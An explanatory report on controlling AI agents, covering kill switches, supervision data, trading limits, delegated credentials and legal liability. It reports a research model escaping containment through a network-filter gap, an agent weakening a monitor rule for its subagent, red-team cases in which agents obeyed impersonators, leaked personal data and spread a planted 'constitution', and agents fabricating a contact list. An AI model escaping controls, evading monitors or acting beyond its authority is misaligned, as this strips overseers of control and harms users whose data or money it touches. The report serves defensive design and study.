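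On September 20, 2026, a research model that was supposed to be offline found a gap in the network filtering and contacted an outside chatbot. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment, and its kill switch* (2026), the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand. If the person who acknowledged the alert had immediately decided to stop the run, a 35-second halt would have ended it after about 19 minutes. That would probably still have been too late to prevent the first outside message, and only better filtering could have prevented it.

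Control Room also stops model output if it goes down itself. The shop could copy this by having the harness check every minute for a "continue" signal from a separate program and stop paying refunds if the signal doesn't arrive. However, a crash in the separate program would then interrupt refunds unnecessarily.

Another way to save time is to pause the agent before asking a person what to do. OpenAI has built a monitor for long tasks that can pause a session and alert the user, who then decides whether the agent should continue. The user's decision time does not count towards the time budget because the agent is paused while they decide. This would suit a refund agent that runs overnight, although a false alarm at midnight would delay refunds until morning.

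OpenAI's monitoring system can't automatically stop every agent that companies build on its models. To block a conversation, the system has to link each new request to the earlier ones. OpenAI's documentation lists some types of request for which it can do this, and others for which it can only send an alert. The monitoring doesn't cover requests made through the Chat Completions interface. A company could easily set up alerts without realising that it has no automatic stop.

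### Whether experienced users supervise better

The best data on how people supervise running agents comes from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026), which analysed millions of interactions. Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approval in about 20% of sessions, while those with around 750 sessions used it in over 40%.

More experienced users also interrupted Claude Code more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for users with about 10 sessions. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or the user interrupts it.) Anthropic takes the two trends together as a sign that experienced users still oversee the agent but have moved from approving each action to watching and stepping in.

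That may be right, but the numbers would look much the same if users had become no more attentive. Users who turn off approval prompts have to interrupt the agent to make corrections they could previously make by refusing a prompt.

In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, users supplied missing technical context or corrections in 32% of cases, and interrupted because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much in 17%. In another 7% they had received enough help, and in 7% they wanted to take the next step themselves. These reasons don't suggest that users were mostly catching dangerous actions. Some corrections may have prevented harm, but the categories don't show how many.

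Experienced users may also differ from beginners in other ways. The data on experience covers people who signed up after September 19, 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions by mid-February averaged about five sessions a day. Anthropic notes that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input. Among Anthropic's own staff, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while the success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Since results can improve while interventions fall, more interruptions aren't good evidence of better supervision.

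The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, but the longest turns (the top one in a thousand) grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October and January. Few people will watch a screen for 45 minutes, so noticing a problem during these turns depends on alerts or on the agent stopping to ask. Claude Code stopped to ask more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest.

Researchers could test this directly by planting a simulated harmful action in the middle of a long run and recording how many users stopped it and how quickly. In a similar experiment Anthropic ran in August with approval prompts, people missed most of the dangerous commands. That result supports the company's view that requiring approval for every action adds friction without necessarily adding safety, but it doesn't show that people do better when they watch the agent run.

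People learning to supervise agents can also recover from mistakes unusually easily in coding, because they can test code and often restore an earlier version. Only 0.8% of nearly a million actions by agents that other companies had built on Anthropic's models appeared irreversible. Anthropic's example of an irreversible action is emailing a customer, which the refund agent does routinely.

### Trading limits and Knight Capital

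Automated trading systems can send thousands of orders in a second and cause harm before anyone can react, so people have to set limits in advance and let software enforce them. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted Rule 15c3-5 in November 2010 for brokers with direct access to the markets. The rule requires controls reasonably designed to block erroneous orders, as well as orders that would take a customer or the firm past a preset credit or capital threshold. These pre-trade limits apply before an order reaches the market. The broker must review the controls regularly, and its chief executive must certify them.

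The rule was already in force when Knight Capital, a large US broker, lost more than $460 million on August 1, 2012. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a technician failed to install new code on one of the eight servers that sent Knight's orders to market. That server still held code for a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused an old on/off setting, and on the missed server this setting switched the old function back on.

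The old function split a customer's order into smaller ones and was meant to stop once the customer's order was filled. But in 2005 Knight had moved the counter that triggered the stop, and had never retested the function. The server turned 212 customer orders into millions of orders in about 45 minutes. These produced 4 million trades in 154 stocks and left Knight unintentionally holding about $3.5 billion of shares and owing about $3.15 billion of others.

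Starting at about 8:01 a.m., before the market opened at 9:30, an internal system sent Knight's staff 97 emails that mentioned the old function by name. Nobody acted on them, because Knight hadn't designed the emails as alerts and staff generally didn't read them.

Once trading began, senior staff at Knight saw a large position building up in one account. Their monitoring screen didn't show the account's limit, sent no alerts and fell behind when trading was heavy. Knight had no procedure for such an incident and stayed connected to the market while its technicians looked for the cause.

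The account had a $2 million limit, but no software enforced it. The unwanted positions grew by an average of about $2.5 million a second that morning, so they would have hit an enforced limit almost at once. By contrast, a stop that worked perfectly but took 35 seconds would have let through about $86 million of positions, even if someone had pressed it in the first second.

The SEC also noted that Knight lacked a simpler control, a comparison of the orders leaving the router with those entering it. The refund agent's harness could likewise compare refunds paid with requests received. Knight paid a $12 million penalty without admitting or denying the findings, and the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013) reports that the losses had brought it close to bankruptcy.

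Since January 2018, the European Commission's Delegated Regulation 2017/589 has also explicitly required a firm that trades by algorithm to have a "kill functionality" that can immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders on every trading venue. The firm's monitoring must also raise alerts within five seconds of the relevant event. A kill function could have cut short the 45 minutes at Knight, but it can't reverse completed trades, so the firm would still have held the positions it had already taken.

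Software security is moving in the same direction as trading. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) cites a 2025 US government contest that banned human involvement, in which AI systems found 54 of 63 planted flaws and 18 unknown ones in real software. Ghanem would base the amount of autonomy on an action's consequences, reversibility and urgency, how easily someone can verify it, and whether an attacker could exploit it. People would still have the authority to halt the system as a last resort, because every automated check inside it might be compromised.

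### Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons

The US Department of Defense applies some of the same ideas to weapons. Its Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, defines an autonomous weapon as one that can select and engage targets without further intervention once an operator has activated it. The definition includes supervised weapons, which an operator can override. It doesn't cover a system like Maven, in which a user orders each strike.

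The directive requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and what counts as appropriate depends on the weapon and the situation. It does not ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve each strike, although people often describe it as requiring a human in the loop. A commander might exercise judgment by switching on a ship's missile defences in a particular stretch of sea. Execution is then bounded by time and place instead of money, because the weapon must complete its engagements within the time and area the commander intended, or else stop or ask for further input.

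Most new autonomous weapons need approval from senior officials before formal development and again before use in the field. The deputy secretary of defense can waive this review for urgent military need. Supervised weapons that defend crewed ships, vehicles and bases against very fast or very large attacks are exempt. An incoming missile may leave only seconds to respond, so waiting for a person to approve the shot could cause irreversible harm. The operator can override the weapon, but is unlikely to spot a mistaken target and cancel the shot in that time.

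The department issued the directive in 2012 and revised it in January 2023, and the revised version was still current in early 2026. Because the directive is department policy, a defense secretary can change it without a vote in Congress. A law passed in December 2023 requires only that the department notify the congressional defense committees of any change within 30 days.

### The dispute over handing decisions to AI

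With trading limits and missile defences, people still decide what the machine is for. In November 2026, leaders of AI companies argued publicly over whether very capable AI should ever take over some of those larger decisions. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported that some Anthropic employees believe humanity will hand authority to superintelligent systems, and in many cases should.

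Supporters of letting AI make decisions on its own argue that once it demonstrably prevents disasters or cures diseases better than any person, people will die if it isn't allowed to decide. They compare this to self-driving cars, saying that people should drive much less if statistics show the cars are safer than human drivers. In February, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said "we really want to turn it over" to AI in "life-critical, safety-critical cases". He has also said that people should stay in charge in many cases even if they make worse decisions.

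The experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled give this argument some support. When the AI was better than people at a task, people working with it usually did worse than the AI alone. But those tasks had right answers that researchers could score, and car crashes can be counted too. No comparable score exists for how to divide a country's income, which Amodei's 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* imagines AI systems doing in one possible future economy. An AI can be better at predicting what a policy will do, but that doesn't settle which result people ought to want.

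Critics think handing over some decisions could gradually lead to society losing control altogether. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the idea of a gradual handover "terrible" (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*).

Amodei replied that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. He said AI should remain subject to democratic processes and, comparing the question to old arguments about autocracy, that faster decisions don't justify giving up self-determination. He also distinguished AI that governs society from AI that completes a task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) noted that he didn't address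 his earlier remarks. Axios, which published Mills's article, stood by it.

He also accused rivals of using phrases like "human control" as positioning while building much the same products. Constantin (2026) reported in *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’ to AI* that Mustafa Suleyman, who leads AI at Microsoft, agreed. The accusation has some merit. In their reported remarks, none of the critics explains whether a person should be able to overrule a machine that is measurably safer, which is the hard case.

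Amodei's distinction has its own gap, because many tasks also involve governing. An agent that decides a disability benefit claim from start to finish completes a task, but it also exercises the state's power over the claimant. If agents decide every such claim, they largely determine how the benefit works, even though parliament never voted to give them that control.

Given the time budget, a better distinction may be whether people can still stop the system in practice. A city that allows self-driving cars can withdraw them if crashes rise, even though people make none of the driving decisions. Stopping a system that allocates a country's resources is much harder, especially if the people who used to do the job have left or forgotten how. The historian Yuval Noah Harari, whom Castro quotes, fears that within 5 to 20 years people will no longer understand finance, politics or science. They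 might then keep the legal power to stop a system but be unable to tell when to use it.

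## Agents that coordinate other agents and people

Suppose the shop recalls a batch of kettles and tells a coordinating agent to refund everyone affected by Friday. The agent then has to:

1. Divide the goal into parts, such as finding the orders, removing customers who already have a refund, paying the rest and emailing everyone.
2. Assign each part to a program, another agent or a person. A warehouse worker might read batch numbers off the unsold stock.
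3. Grant the access each part needs. The email agent needs names and addresses but no card details.
4. Merge the results. If the order database lists 310 kettles and the warehouse's records show 290, someone or something has to settle the difference before any money moves.

*Intelligent AI Delegation*, by Google DeepMind researchers Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), would add a condition to the first step. An agent should hand over a part only if someone can verify the result, and should otherwise keep dividing it. "Refund everyone affected" is hard to verify, but the shop can check a list of every order from batch 7 against its database. The researchers would skip the whole procedure for short, low-stakes jobs, because organising the work can take more effort than doing it. Dealing with a single cracked kettle is probably one of those jobs.

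Few organisations use agents to coordinate other agents and people yet. For *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) asked people in several industries what they were deploying in mid-2026. They found that organisations had plenty of agents but rarely connected them on purpose. Coding tools were the main exception, because they start worker agents to handle parts of a job in parallel. Some customer-service systems route a query to a specialist agent, but usually only one agent is active at a time.

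### Large effects with little execution

The agent running the recall may have no authority to pay anyone. But if the payment agent pays every name on the list it receives, the coordinating agent has decided all of those refunds at once. If it misreads the recall notice as covering batches 7 and 8, the shop will refund several hundred kettles that aren't faulty, even if every later step works correctly.

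Some evidence suggests that later steps rarely correct a bad plan. Reid and colleagues cite Barrak's study of a system with a planning agent, an executing agent and a critic. Barrak found that a flawed initial plan was the strongest single predictor of failure, and that the later agents corrected only a small fraction of the errors they received.

*Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment* (Trumpler, Furlan de Assis and colleagues, 2026) ranks coordination above planning and execution for its influence on a system, based on a review of other research. The paper's own experiment tested whether more autonomous agents had lower costs in the beer distribution game, a simulated supply chain in which each company orders stock from the next. The link was weak, with autonomy helping companies far from the customer and hurting those close to it.

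Restricting what a coordinating agent can execute therefore leaves most of its influence in place. The shop is better protected if a manager approves the list before it goes to the payment agent.

### Central planners, peers and AI managers

With central planning, one agent holds the whole task and assigns the parts. Staff can see where an instruction came from and have one place to intervene. But everything depends on that agent, and Tomašev and colleagues point out that it also has a limited "span of control", just as a human manager can oversee only so many staff.

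Peer agents pass work among themselves with no one in charge, so the failure of one needn't stop the rest, but there may be nobody who checks the work as a whole. In mid-2025, four agents in a public experiment called the AI Village were organising an event together. According to Reid and colleagues, one of them invented a list of 93 contacts. A second agent, asked to look the list up, created an empty file with a plausible name, and the others treated the file as proof that the list existed. They searched for it for four days, while people kept telling them that there was no list.

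Agreement between peer agents is also weak evidence because agents, like automated reviewers, often make the same errors. Reid and colleagues cite a comparison of more than 350 models in which, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time.

An agent can also assign work to people, as software in ride-hailing and delivery companies already does. Tomašev and colleagues cite research that links such systems to stress and worse jobs. Assigning work to people also creates a safety risk. If the agent asks a worker whether parcel 4417 has arrived, the worker may answer "yes" without mentioning that the box contains a brick. If that answer triggers the refund, the worker has more or less decided the refund without knowing it. The agent should ask what is in the box, and the shop should tell the worker how the answer will be used.

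Tomašev and colleagues borrow the term "authority gradient" from aviation for a gap in standing so wide that the junior person doesn't speak up. Workers might not challenge an instruction from the company's system, particularly if the same system measures their speed. Sub-agents may also comply too readily, because developers train models to follow instructions.

### Rules for passing authority on

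A sub-agent should receive no more authority than its parent holds, and preferably only what its part of the job needs:

*permissions of the sub-agent ⊆ permissions of the parent.*

Security engineers use the term attenuation for a parent agent giving a sub-agent narrower authority than its own. A parent that may refund only kettles, up to $100, can create a sub-agent that may refund kettles up to $40, but not one that may refund toasters.

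The rule seems to prevent a coordinating agent that can't pay from giving anyone else the authority to pay. *Attenuating Authorization Tokens for Agentic Delegation Chains* (Niyikiza, 2026) avoids this by using two kinds of signed digital credentials, called tokens. A delegation token lets its holder pass on authority over certain tools without using them, and an execution token lets its holder use them. The coordinating agent could hold a delegation token and give the payment agent an execution token.

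Attenuation alone doesn't protect the shop's money. Suppose the shop gives a coordinating agent a cap of $5,000 a day, and the agent creates five sub-agents, one for each department. If each sub-agent copies the cap, every grant follows the rule because no sub-agent has a higher cap than its parent, but together the five can pay out $25,000 a day. If each of them creates five more with the same cap, the 25 agents at the bottom can pay out $125,000 a day.

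Budgets therefore have to be subtracted from the parent's, like money:

*sum of the sub-agents' budgets + whatever the parent keeps ≤ the parent's budget.*

The simplest way to do this is to give each sub-agent $1,000. Total exposure stays at $5,000, but the electronics agent may run out by mid-morning while the clothing agent has spent only $80. With a shared ledger, each sub-agent reserves money from the same $5,000 before it pays, so busy departments can use money that quieter ones don't need. But one faulty sub-agent could drain the pool and leave honest customers of the other departments waiting. To limit this, the shop could add a ceiling of $2,000 for each sub-agent. The ceilings add up to $10,000, but the ledger still stops all payments at $5,000.

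Grants should also expire, and a sub-agent's grant should never outlast its parent agent's. In an example from *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026), a user authorises an agent to trade up to $50,000 between two set times. The agent's credential expires at the second time, and the user can revoke it earlier.

Expiry matters more in a chain because sub-agents can keep running after the agent that created them stops. If an employee shuts down the coordinating agent, its five sub-agents may go on paying refunds unnoticed. Reid and colleagues recommend that a shutdown signal pass down to every sub-agent, that each agent have a limited lifespan, and that the platform cap how many can run at once. The signal is faster than a time limit, but if the coordinating agent has crashed, the signal may never arrive, and the time limit will still stop the sub-agents.

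Finally, each action should trace back to a principal. Bucci and Lu, in *Governance of Delegated Authority Problem Space Report*, argue that when nobody can reconstruct the chain of grants behind an action, the basis for the authority becomes unclear. For each refund, the shop's log should identify the agent that paid, the agents that passed the request along, and the employee who started the recall. If all five sub-agents share one login, the log can't show which of them paid. Raut (2026), in *Transaction Tokens For Agents*, proposes replacing the token at every handoff while preserving the identities of the original principal and agent. (Who is legally responsible for harm along the chain is a separate question.)

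All of this depends on software carrying the limits. In one of OpenAI's October cases, an agent weakened the rule against disabling a monitor when it passed the rule to its subagent. If the limits are in a signed token rather than a sentence that the coordinating agent can reword, the agent can't widen them without invalidating the signature.

### The confused deputy

A confused deputy is a program that is led to use its authority for someone who lacks that authority. The name comes from a 1988 paper by Hardy.

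Suppose the shop has an email agent that can't pay and a payment agent that can. A customer sends a message that leads the email agent to write to the payment agent, "The manager has approved $900 for order 4417." The payment agent, which is the deputy here, pays. Nobody stole a password, and both agents used only tools they had permission to use.

Ordinary software has the same weakness, but Reid and colleagues think language models are especially prone to it, because developers generally don't train them to question the authority of whoever prompts them. Agents that exchange free text can also phrase an official-sounding request in many different ways.

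The remedy is to judge a request by the authority of whoever made it. In the shop's system, the email agent would have to attach its own credential, which covers only reading and sending email, so the harness would refuse the payment however convincing the message was. If a manager had approved the $900, the request would carry a credential from the manager. Reid and colleagues propose repeating this check at every sensitive action, since someone may have withdrawn a permission after the task began.

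An agent could also get around its limits by starting a new agent with wider permissions. The shop can prevent this by basing a new agent's permissions on its creator's instead of on a standard template.

### "Agents of Chaos"

Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026), in *Agents of Chaos*, tested whom agents obey when many people can talk to them. They set up six OpenClaw agents, four running on Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent had its own virtual machine, an email account, lasting memory and access to a chat server. Each also had an owner, who had set it up and controlled it. The agents could run any command and edit their own instructions. For two weeks in early 2026, twenty AI researchers talked to the agents and tried to make them fail.

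In several cases, agents obeyed people who weren't their owners:

- A researcher claimed to be in a hurry and got one agent to hand over a list of 124 emails, followed by the full text of nine that had nothing to do with him.
- An agent refused to reveal a social security number when asked for it directly. Asked to forward the whole email, it sent the number along with bank and medical details.
- A researcher changed his display name to the owner's. In the same channel, the agent noticed that the account's ID hadn't changed and refused to cooperate. In a new private channel it accepted the name, deleted its own memory files and reassigned administrative access.
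- A researcher persuaded an agent to adopt a "constitution" on a web page that the researcher could edit, and later added "holidays" with special rules. The agent tried to get another agent to shut down, removed people from the chat server and, unprompted, shared the page with another agent.

The agents also refused to forge an email's sender or to alter stored emails, and they rejected commands hidden in images and fake system messages. Communication between agents, which had spread the bad constitution in one case, also spread a useful warning. One agent told another that the same researcher was asking both of them for access to files, and the second agent became more cautious.

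Shapira and colleagues looked for examples because a single one proves that a weakness exists. Their cases don't measure how often agents obey strangers, and newer models might do better. The agents also had almost no enforced limits. A harness that compared the sender's account ID with the owner's before any sensitive action would have defeated the change of display name. That check would be less effective against the constitution, because the agent's own memory pointed to that page and the agent could read it while working for its real owner.

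Most of these cases involve one agent and one person, so they are better evidence about confused authority than about coordination. In one exception, a researcher told two agents to reply to each other's messages. They had kept going for at least nine days, designed a coordination system that nobody wanted, and used about 60,000 tokens (the units of text that models process). That is few tokens for nine days, but the task had no end point, and faster or more expensive agents could have cost a lot.

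### When agents belong to different organisations

The shop can impose every rule above on its own agents. Reid and colleagues, who work at the Gradient Institute and wrote their August 2026 framework for the Australian government, sort systems by the minimum set of rules that binds all the agents in them. The examples in this table apply their three tiers to the shop:

| Tier | Who governs the agents | Example for the shop | What the shop can control |
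|---|---|---|---|
| Singular | One organisation | Its coordinating agent and five sub-agents | Permissions, budgets and shutdown for all of them |
| Federated | Several organisations under agreed rules | A courier's agent that confirms returned parcels | Its own agents directly, and the courier's only through the agreement |
| Open | No common authority | A customer's personal agent that files a claim | Its own agents, and which requests they accept |

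A shop can easily put itself in the wrong row by assuming that it runs a closed system because its customers are people. Once a customer has an agent write the messages, the system includes an agent that the shop doesn't govern. That agent could try fifty versions of a claim in the time a person takes to write one.

Even within one organisation, agents misunderstand each other. The framework cites a study that attributed about a third of failures in multi-agent systems to poor coordination between agents. In the framework's example, a chatbot asks a booking agent in plain text for flights to Sydney. The booking agent assumes that the traveller is an executive at head office and books business class from the wrong airport. A form with an empty "departure airport" field would have made it ask. For the shop, a form with fields for the order, batch and amount would also give the harness specific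 values to check.

The framework matches possible controls to failures and identifies who could apply them, but each organisation chooses which to use. It is most useful for showing that the shop has less control at each successive tier. The shop can shut down its own sub-agents, but it needs a contract that requires the courier to shut down the courier's sub-agents. If the agent belongs to a customer, the shop can only stop responding to it.

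### Proposals and standards for delegated credentials

*Intelligent AI Delegation* looks furthest ahead, to markets in which agents bid for tasks and build reputations. Agents with good records would get more authority, and a sudden drop in an agent's reputation would cancel its credentials throughout the delegation chain. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that an agent could build a good record by accepting only easy jobs. They also propose credentials that each agent in the chain can restrict further, for instance to read-only access to one folder.

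Their review of existing protocols is more immediately useful. They find that MCP, a common way of connecting models to tools, gives access to a whole tool and has no built-in way to narrow that access. A2A, which agents use to exchange tasks, accepts tasks marked as complete without verifying them.

Engineers are working on the credentials at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards. Most proposals build on OAuth, a standard that lets people give an app limited access to an account without sharing their password. An existing extension lets an agent get a narrower token for a sub-agent, but the agent has to contact a central server each time. Niyikiza considers this impractical for agents that make many calls in quick succession. In the March 2026 version of Niyikiza's draft, any holder of a token can create a narrower one on its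 own, and the software that controls access to a tool verifies the whole chain of tokens without contacting the issuer.

That design works better for permissions than for spending limits. A check made without contacting another system can't account for what four other sub-agents have just spent, or detect that the shop cancelled a grant a minute ago. The shop would still need the shared ledger and tokens that expire after a few minutes.

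*AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) takes a more conservative approach and would apply existing standards to agents instead of inventing new ones. The group behind the draft includes employees of OpenAI, Amazon Web Services and Okta. Each agent gets a unique identifier and short-lived credentials, and the model never has access to them. The draft advises against fixed API keys (long-lived passwords for programs) because they don't show which agent is using them.

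In July, Sweeney (2026) noted in *Credential Delegation Protocol for AI Agents in Multi-System Environments* that no current specification defined how these parts fit together, and proposed one. All of these documents are drafts, which expire after six months unless someone renews or replaces them, so a shop that builds on one today may have to rebuild later.

Few of the proposals come with tests. *Overlaying Governance* (2026), which adds chains of delegation to a company's existing access rules, reports formal proofs and an empirical evaluation. Niyikiza's draft has sections on a reference implementation and formal verification. Proofs can establish that a sub-agent's token never grants more authority than its parent's, but not that the coordinating agent chose sensible limits. Kasselman and colleagues rely on standards that companies already use widely, though mostly for ordinary programs.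 The DeepMind proposal and the Gradient Institute's framework report no experiments of their own.

The closest experimental support comes from Progent's tests against planted instructions, which used single agents. An obvious next experiment would be to repeat "Agents of Chaos" with the same twenty researchers, adding attenuated credentials, a shared budget and a check on who is making each request.

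## Who is accountable when an agent acts

A signed token can show which agent paid a refund and who gave the agent authority to do so, but it doesn't determine who has to justify the refund or who bears the loss if it was a mistake.

### Answering, paying and explaining

"Accountable" can mean having to answer for a decision, having to pay for the loss, or being able to explain how the decision came about. Whoever answers for a decision has to justify it and put things right, and may face discipline or prosecution.

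Suppose the refund agent wrongly refuses a $900 refund for a coffee machine. The head of customer service may have to answer for the refusal, while the shop pays for it. Perhaps only an engineer with access to the logs can explain why the agent refused. If that engineer works for the company that built the agent, the shop can't explain the decision it has to pay for.

An insurer can pay for a loss without being accountable for it, and Knight Capital paid its penalty without admitting the SEC's findings. The trading rule in that case makes a broker's chief executive accountable for the firm's controls, which settles in advance part of the question of who is accountable.

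### How responsibility shifts with the arrangement

The user gives the agent its task. In the shop, the user is the employee who runs the agent. The deploying organisation sets the agent's limits. The developer builds the model or the harness, which often come from different companies. The reviewer allows or refuses actions.

The table shows which choices each party can fairly answer for. It doesn't state the law, and in all four arrangements a wronged customer would normally claim from the shop.

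| Arrangement | User | Reviewer | Deploying organisation | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommending | The decision, if there was time and information to judge it | Usually the same person as the user | Workload, targets and what staff get to see | Faults in the advice and claims about its accuracy |
| Approved action | The task as given | What a careful person could have caught from the prompt | Which actions need approval, and who reviews them | That the prompt is accurate and only the approved action runs |
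| Action within limits | The task as given | Later audits | The limits, and every action inside them | That the limits hold |
| Coordination | The goal and the deadline | The plan, if someone approved it | Each grant of authority, and which outside agents it trusts | Its own agent, though faults are hard to separate |

As the agent's authority widens, responsibility moves from the person who handles a case to the people who designed the system. No employee decides on a $40 refund within the agent's limits, so the owner who set the $100 limit is accountable for it. If the reviewer is a model, it can't be held accountable or pay compensation, so its share of the responsibility falls on the shop that relied on it and the vendor that supplied it.

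People who use personal agents are more exposed because they have no organisation behind them. *Your AI assistant is acting in your name. Who signed off?* (Vogel, 2026) retells a Forbes report about an investor, Jason Yeh, who asked an assistant called Instinct to find open dinner reservations. It booked a table, and Yeh faced a $200 cancellation fee. The restaurant had done nothing wrong, so Yeh loses the money unless the assistant's maker refunds it.

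Vogel, who runs EqualAI, an organisation that promotes AI governance, argues that companies should decide before deployment who investigates an unauthorized action, who can halt the agent and how users get their money back. In a crisis that EqualAI simulated for senior executives, the vendor contracts did not specify who was accountable for an agent's errors, and everyone had assumed that somebody else was responsible for oversight. The company was invented, so the exercise is weak evidence of how common these gaps are, but a shop can check its own contract for them in an afternoon.

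Developers may have to pay damages more often. An EU directive adopted in 2024 treats software as a product for liability purposes and covers products that go on the market after December 9, 2026. It applies to injuries, damaged property and lost data, but not to purely financial losses, so it wouldn't help a customer whose refund an agent wrongly refused.

### Actual and apparent authority

Under long-established agency law, an agent is a person who agrees to act on a principal's behalf and under the principal's control. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), an influential summary of US law, distinguishes two kinds of authority.

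An agent has actual authority when the agent reasonably believes, from what the principal has communicated, that the principal wants the action done. An agent has apparent authority when something the principal said or did leads an outsider to reasonably believe that the agent has authority.

For example, a shop tells a human clerk at its refund desk never to refund more than $100 without asking. The clerk promises a customer $900. The clerk has no actual authority to do so, but the shop is probably bound by the promise because it put the clerk at the desk and the customer had never heard of the limit. A customer who knew about the limit or tricked the clerk couldn't rely on apparent authority.

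An AI system is not an agent in the legal sense. Legal agency requires two legal persons, and the agent has to consent to the relationship, owes the principal loyalty and can be sued. Under the *Restatement*, computer programs are instruments of the people who use them. Most US states, under a model law from 1999, enforce contracts that "electronic agents" make without human review, but the contracts bind the people or companies behind the software. The execution authority that a harness enforces is therefore a matter of software permissions and company policy, and gives the AI no legal standing.

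A shop is usually bound by an AI agent's promises much as it is by a clerk's, because the software's message counts as the shop's own. The difference between an agent and a clerk matters more when the agent causes harm. Employers generally have to pay for an employee's carelessness at work, even if they chose, trained and supervised the employee well. If a tool causes the harm, the victim usually has to show that the company itself was careless or that the product was defective. Someone harmed by an AI agent could therefore be worse off than someone harmed by a clerk who did the same thing. One possible fix is to judge the agent's conduct by the standard for a human employee and make the company pay when that conduct falls short.

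In 2017 the European Parliament suggested giving the most advanced robots legal status as "electronic persons". But a robot has no money, so unless the law also required insurance or a fund, the company behind the robot could use that status to avoid liability.

### *Moffatt v. Air Canada*

The best-known ruling on a company's liability for its chatbot is the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). After his grandmother died in November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It replied that passengers who had already travelled could apply for a refund within 90 days, but it linked to a page that ruled this out. Moffatt bought two flights and applied within a week. Air Canada refused, but later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

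Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, but didn't explain why. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, took this to mean that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity" responsible for its own actions, which he called "a remarkable submission". The phrase "a separate legal entity" is his reading of the argument, though it is often attributed to the airline. He held that the chatbot was just part of the website, and that Air Canada was responsible for everything on the site.

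He reached this result without agency law by treating the claim as negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to prove that the airline owed a duty of care and carelessly gave misleading information, and that Moffatt reasonably relied on that information and lost money as a result. The airline had to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars, including 650.88 in damages.

Lawyers mostly agree on the outcome, but the case is a weak precedent. Sookman (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, describes the decision as an incremental step from earlier law on pre-programmed tools. Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, a message to other legal scholars, cautioned that it was a low-level decision with rather superficial analysis. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how its chatbot worked, and Rivers didn't discuss what testing or monitoring would have counted as reasonable care. A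 company that had tested its chatbot thoroughly might have had a real defence.

The reliance requirement also limits how far the case applies to the refund agent. Moffatt bought flights because of the chatbot's answer. If the agent falsely promises $900 to a customer who already owns the broken coffee machine, the customer has usually lost nothing by believing it and would need a different legal ground for a claim, such as contract or consumer law.

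### California's AB 316

Under California's AB 316, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly caused harm may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm", according to the text in AGORA's *California AB 316* (2025). The law took effect on January 1, 2026, according to Counsel Stack's *California § 1714.46* (2025).

The law removes a defence but doesn't create a new right to sue. A claimant still has to show, for example, that the defendant failed to take ordinary care. Defendants can still dispute causation, or argue that the harm wasn't foreseeable or that someone else was at fault. Amendments in September 2025 clarified which defences and evidence the bill would affect (California Legislature, 2025).

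Suppose the refund agent emails one customer's address to another customer, who turns out to be the first customer's abusive former partner. The shop can't defend itself by arguing that the agent acted on its own, but it can argue that nobody could have foreseen the email, or that the developer sold it a faulty product. The developer can reply that the shop gave the agent access to data it didn't need.

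Courts will have to make a fine distinction between "the AI did it by itself" and "nobody could have foreseen it". The second argument should get harder to make as evidence accumulates. Agents overreached in about a fifth of AuthorizationBench runs, so a company can hardly claim that overreach itself was unforeseeable, though it might still persuade a court that a particular kind was.

### When a score is already a decision

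Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data-protection law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorized by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the company must still let the person give their view, contest the decision and have a human intervene.

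Article 22 of the GDPR restricts significant decisions based "solely" on automated processing, which gives companies a reason to add an employee who simply approves each one. Guidance from European regulators rules this out, because a person's involvement counts only if they have the authority and competence to change the decision.

In the SCHUFA ruling (December 2023), the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it in entering into, carrying out or ending a contract. A bank had refused someone a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, supplied a poor score. When the applicant asked how it had calculated the score, SCHUFA gave only a general outline and argued that its clients made the decisions. According to the German court that referred the case, a poor score led to a refusal almost every time, so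 the decision had effectively been made before the bank acted.

The judges worried that if only the bank were treated as making the decision, SCHUFA would owe the applicant no explanation, and the bank couldn't give one because it didn't know how the score was produced. The ruling puts the duty to explain on the party that is able to do so. In a 2025 case about another credit agency, Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the same court held that people are entitled to learn the procedure and principles actually applied to their data, and that handing over a complex formula isn't enough.

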